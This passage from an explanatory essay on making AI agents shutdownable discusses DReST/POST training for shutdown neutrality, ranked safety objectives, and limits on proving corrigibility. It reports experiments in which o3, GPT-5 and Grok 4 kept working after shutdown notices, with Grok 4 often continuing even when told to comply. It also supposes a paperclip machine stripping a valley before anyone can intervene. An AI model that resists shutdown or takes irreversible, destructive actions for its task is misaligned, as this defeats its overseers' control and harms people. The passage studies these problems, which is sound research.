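The controls suggest that DReST training taught the models some neutrality about shutdown rather than just making them more erratic. The trained models still changed the odds of shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their work. In the low-gain test, two models changed the odds less than 50% of the time, which random noise couldn't cause. But on the main test, every model still accepted a loss to influence its shutdown about two thirds of the time or more. The decisions were also hypothetical, and nobody has yet published a test of DReST on language-model agents with real work to finish.

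Models without such training vary widely. Thorstad reports that in Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment with maths problems, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept working after a shutdown notice 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns ordinary agent tasks into shutdown tests for seven newer models.

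### What neutrality costs and what it leaves out

Thorstad mainly objects that POST wastes opportunities. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, a neutral agent picks the short game half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The usefulness score doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best play for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, since in most real work someone else decides when the agent stops, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

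Subagents are a problem here as well. According to a reply to a reader of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a POST agent would build them if that looked like a good move for every possible shutdown time, but the easiest subagent to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral.

Neutrality doesn't protect the valley either. Suppose the machine can make 60 paperclips by nightfall if it strips the valley and 10 if it doesn't, and nobody can shut it down before then. Stripping the valley yields more paperclips no matter when the shutdown comes, so the machine does it. It won't give up paperclips to stop people from switching it off the next morning, but by then the valley's crops and forests will be gone.

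### Safety objectives in a fixed order

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single utility function with five ranked ones. Deferring to people comes first, followed by preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for ranked utilities, in which no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for the loss of a higher-ranked one, and combines them with the ideas behind the off-switch game and POST.

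Nayebi enforces the ranking with gaps between the weights. Suppose each objective scores between 0 and 1, and the weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A machine that completely fails to defer loses 16 points, while perfect scores on everything else add up to only 15. The task reward has an upper limit, so making more paperclips can't outweigh the safety objectives, whereas it could if each death carried a fixed penalty.

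The order is less strict when the machine takes risks. With these weights, it would accept up to a one-in-16 chance of completely failing to defer in exchange for a full task reward. Wider gaps between the weights lower this limit, but not to zero.

Nayebi proves that the design is exactly corrigible in a single round of a partially observable off-switch game. Nayebi also proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation for agents that act over many steps and create other agents, even if the machine has learned each objective with some error and plans imperfectly. That result is relevant to the excavators that utility indifference left running. But if attackers can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever stop being corrigible, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of telling whether any given program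 will ever finish. A computer can still certify the agent's safety over a limited number of steps.

Nayebi's design is the only one of these with an objective that directly opposes stripping the valley before anyone intervenes. That objective measures impact with an extension of attainable utility preservation, so it may share that measure's weaknesses. Making any paperclips has some impact, and if the smallest impact outweighed the whole task, the machine would do nothing. Builders would therefore have to choose a level of impact to ignore. In the earlier example with staples, a threshold of 0.2 would stop the machine from taking the valley's energy if this was its only chance, but not if it could also take the energy a step later, because the measured change in that case was only about 0.11.
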